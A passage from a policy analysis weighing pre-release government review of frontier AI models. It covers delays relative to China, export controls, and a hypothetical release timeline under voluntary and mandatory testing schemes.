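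Chinese developers would not have to wait before selling outside the United States. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 30-day review would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, or about a third of the 93-day lag that Raschka estimated.

This loss does not grow with each release. A developer can train its next model while reviewers test the current one, so after ten releases its newest model would still reach customers 30 days late, not 300. But under a waiting period like Amodei's, the delays can add up from one generation to another if each model has to wait before it can help build the next. The competition with China is therefore a stronger objection to that part of his plan than to pre-release review.

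According to Zvi, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and related technology. Whether the lead is large enough depends on how well those controls work, and the existing export rules have had loopholes. The objection also omits a security benefit of pre-release review, which is that government agencies would see what new American models can do before foreign users did and could prepare defences.

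### One release under two schemes

Suppose an American start-up that has not joined SAFA plans to sell access to a new model from 1 March and to publish its weights on 12 March. With its safeguards removed, the model can help an amateur attack a water company's control systems. In the table, the voluntary scheme is a private body like SAFA that also runs tests, and the mandatory scheme follows the timetable of the American AI Security Act.

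| Date | Voluntary scheme | Mandatory scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | The start-up declines an invitation to submit its model | The start-up gives the model and its safety records to the NSA |
| 11 February | No outsider has seen the model | Testers find the danger; they recommend stronger filters and tell the start-up to keep the weights private |
| 1 March | Sales begin, and the scheme's members start testing the model | The NSA extends its review to test the new filters |
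| 9 March | A member finds the danger and warns the start-up | Testing continues |
| 12 March | The start-up publishes the weights anyway | The weights stay private |
| 31 March | People are sharing copies with the safeguards removed | The filters pass, and sales begin |

The mandatory review protects the water companies, but the start-up loses 30 days of sales and its open release. If the start-up had only six months of funding, those losses could ruin it, so it would need a quick appeal in case the testers were wrong. If the NSA had not finished by 31 March, the start-up could have released the model without a completed review.

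The FRONTIER Act might not have caught the problem. If the start-up had spent less than $1 billion, it would have had to publish its own report on the model but would not have needed an auditor or a verifier. The Commerce Secretary could have issued an emergency order, but only if someone had recognised the danger in time.

Suppose the same developer is in Beijing and has no American business. Under either scheme, it can ignore the NSA and publish the weights on 12 March. American officials could forbid cloud companies to host the model, which would keep it out of most banks and hospitals but would not stop an attacker from downloading it. If the developer wanted American customers for its API, it would have a reason to submit the model, but it would then have to choose between those customers and the open release.
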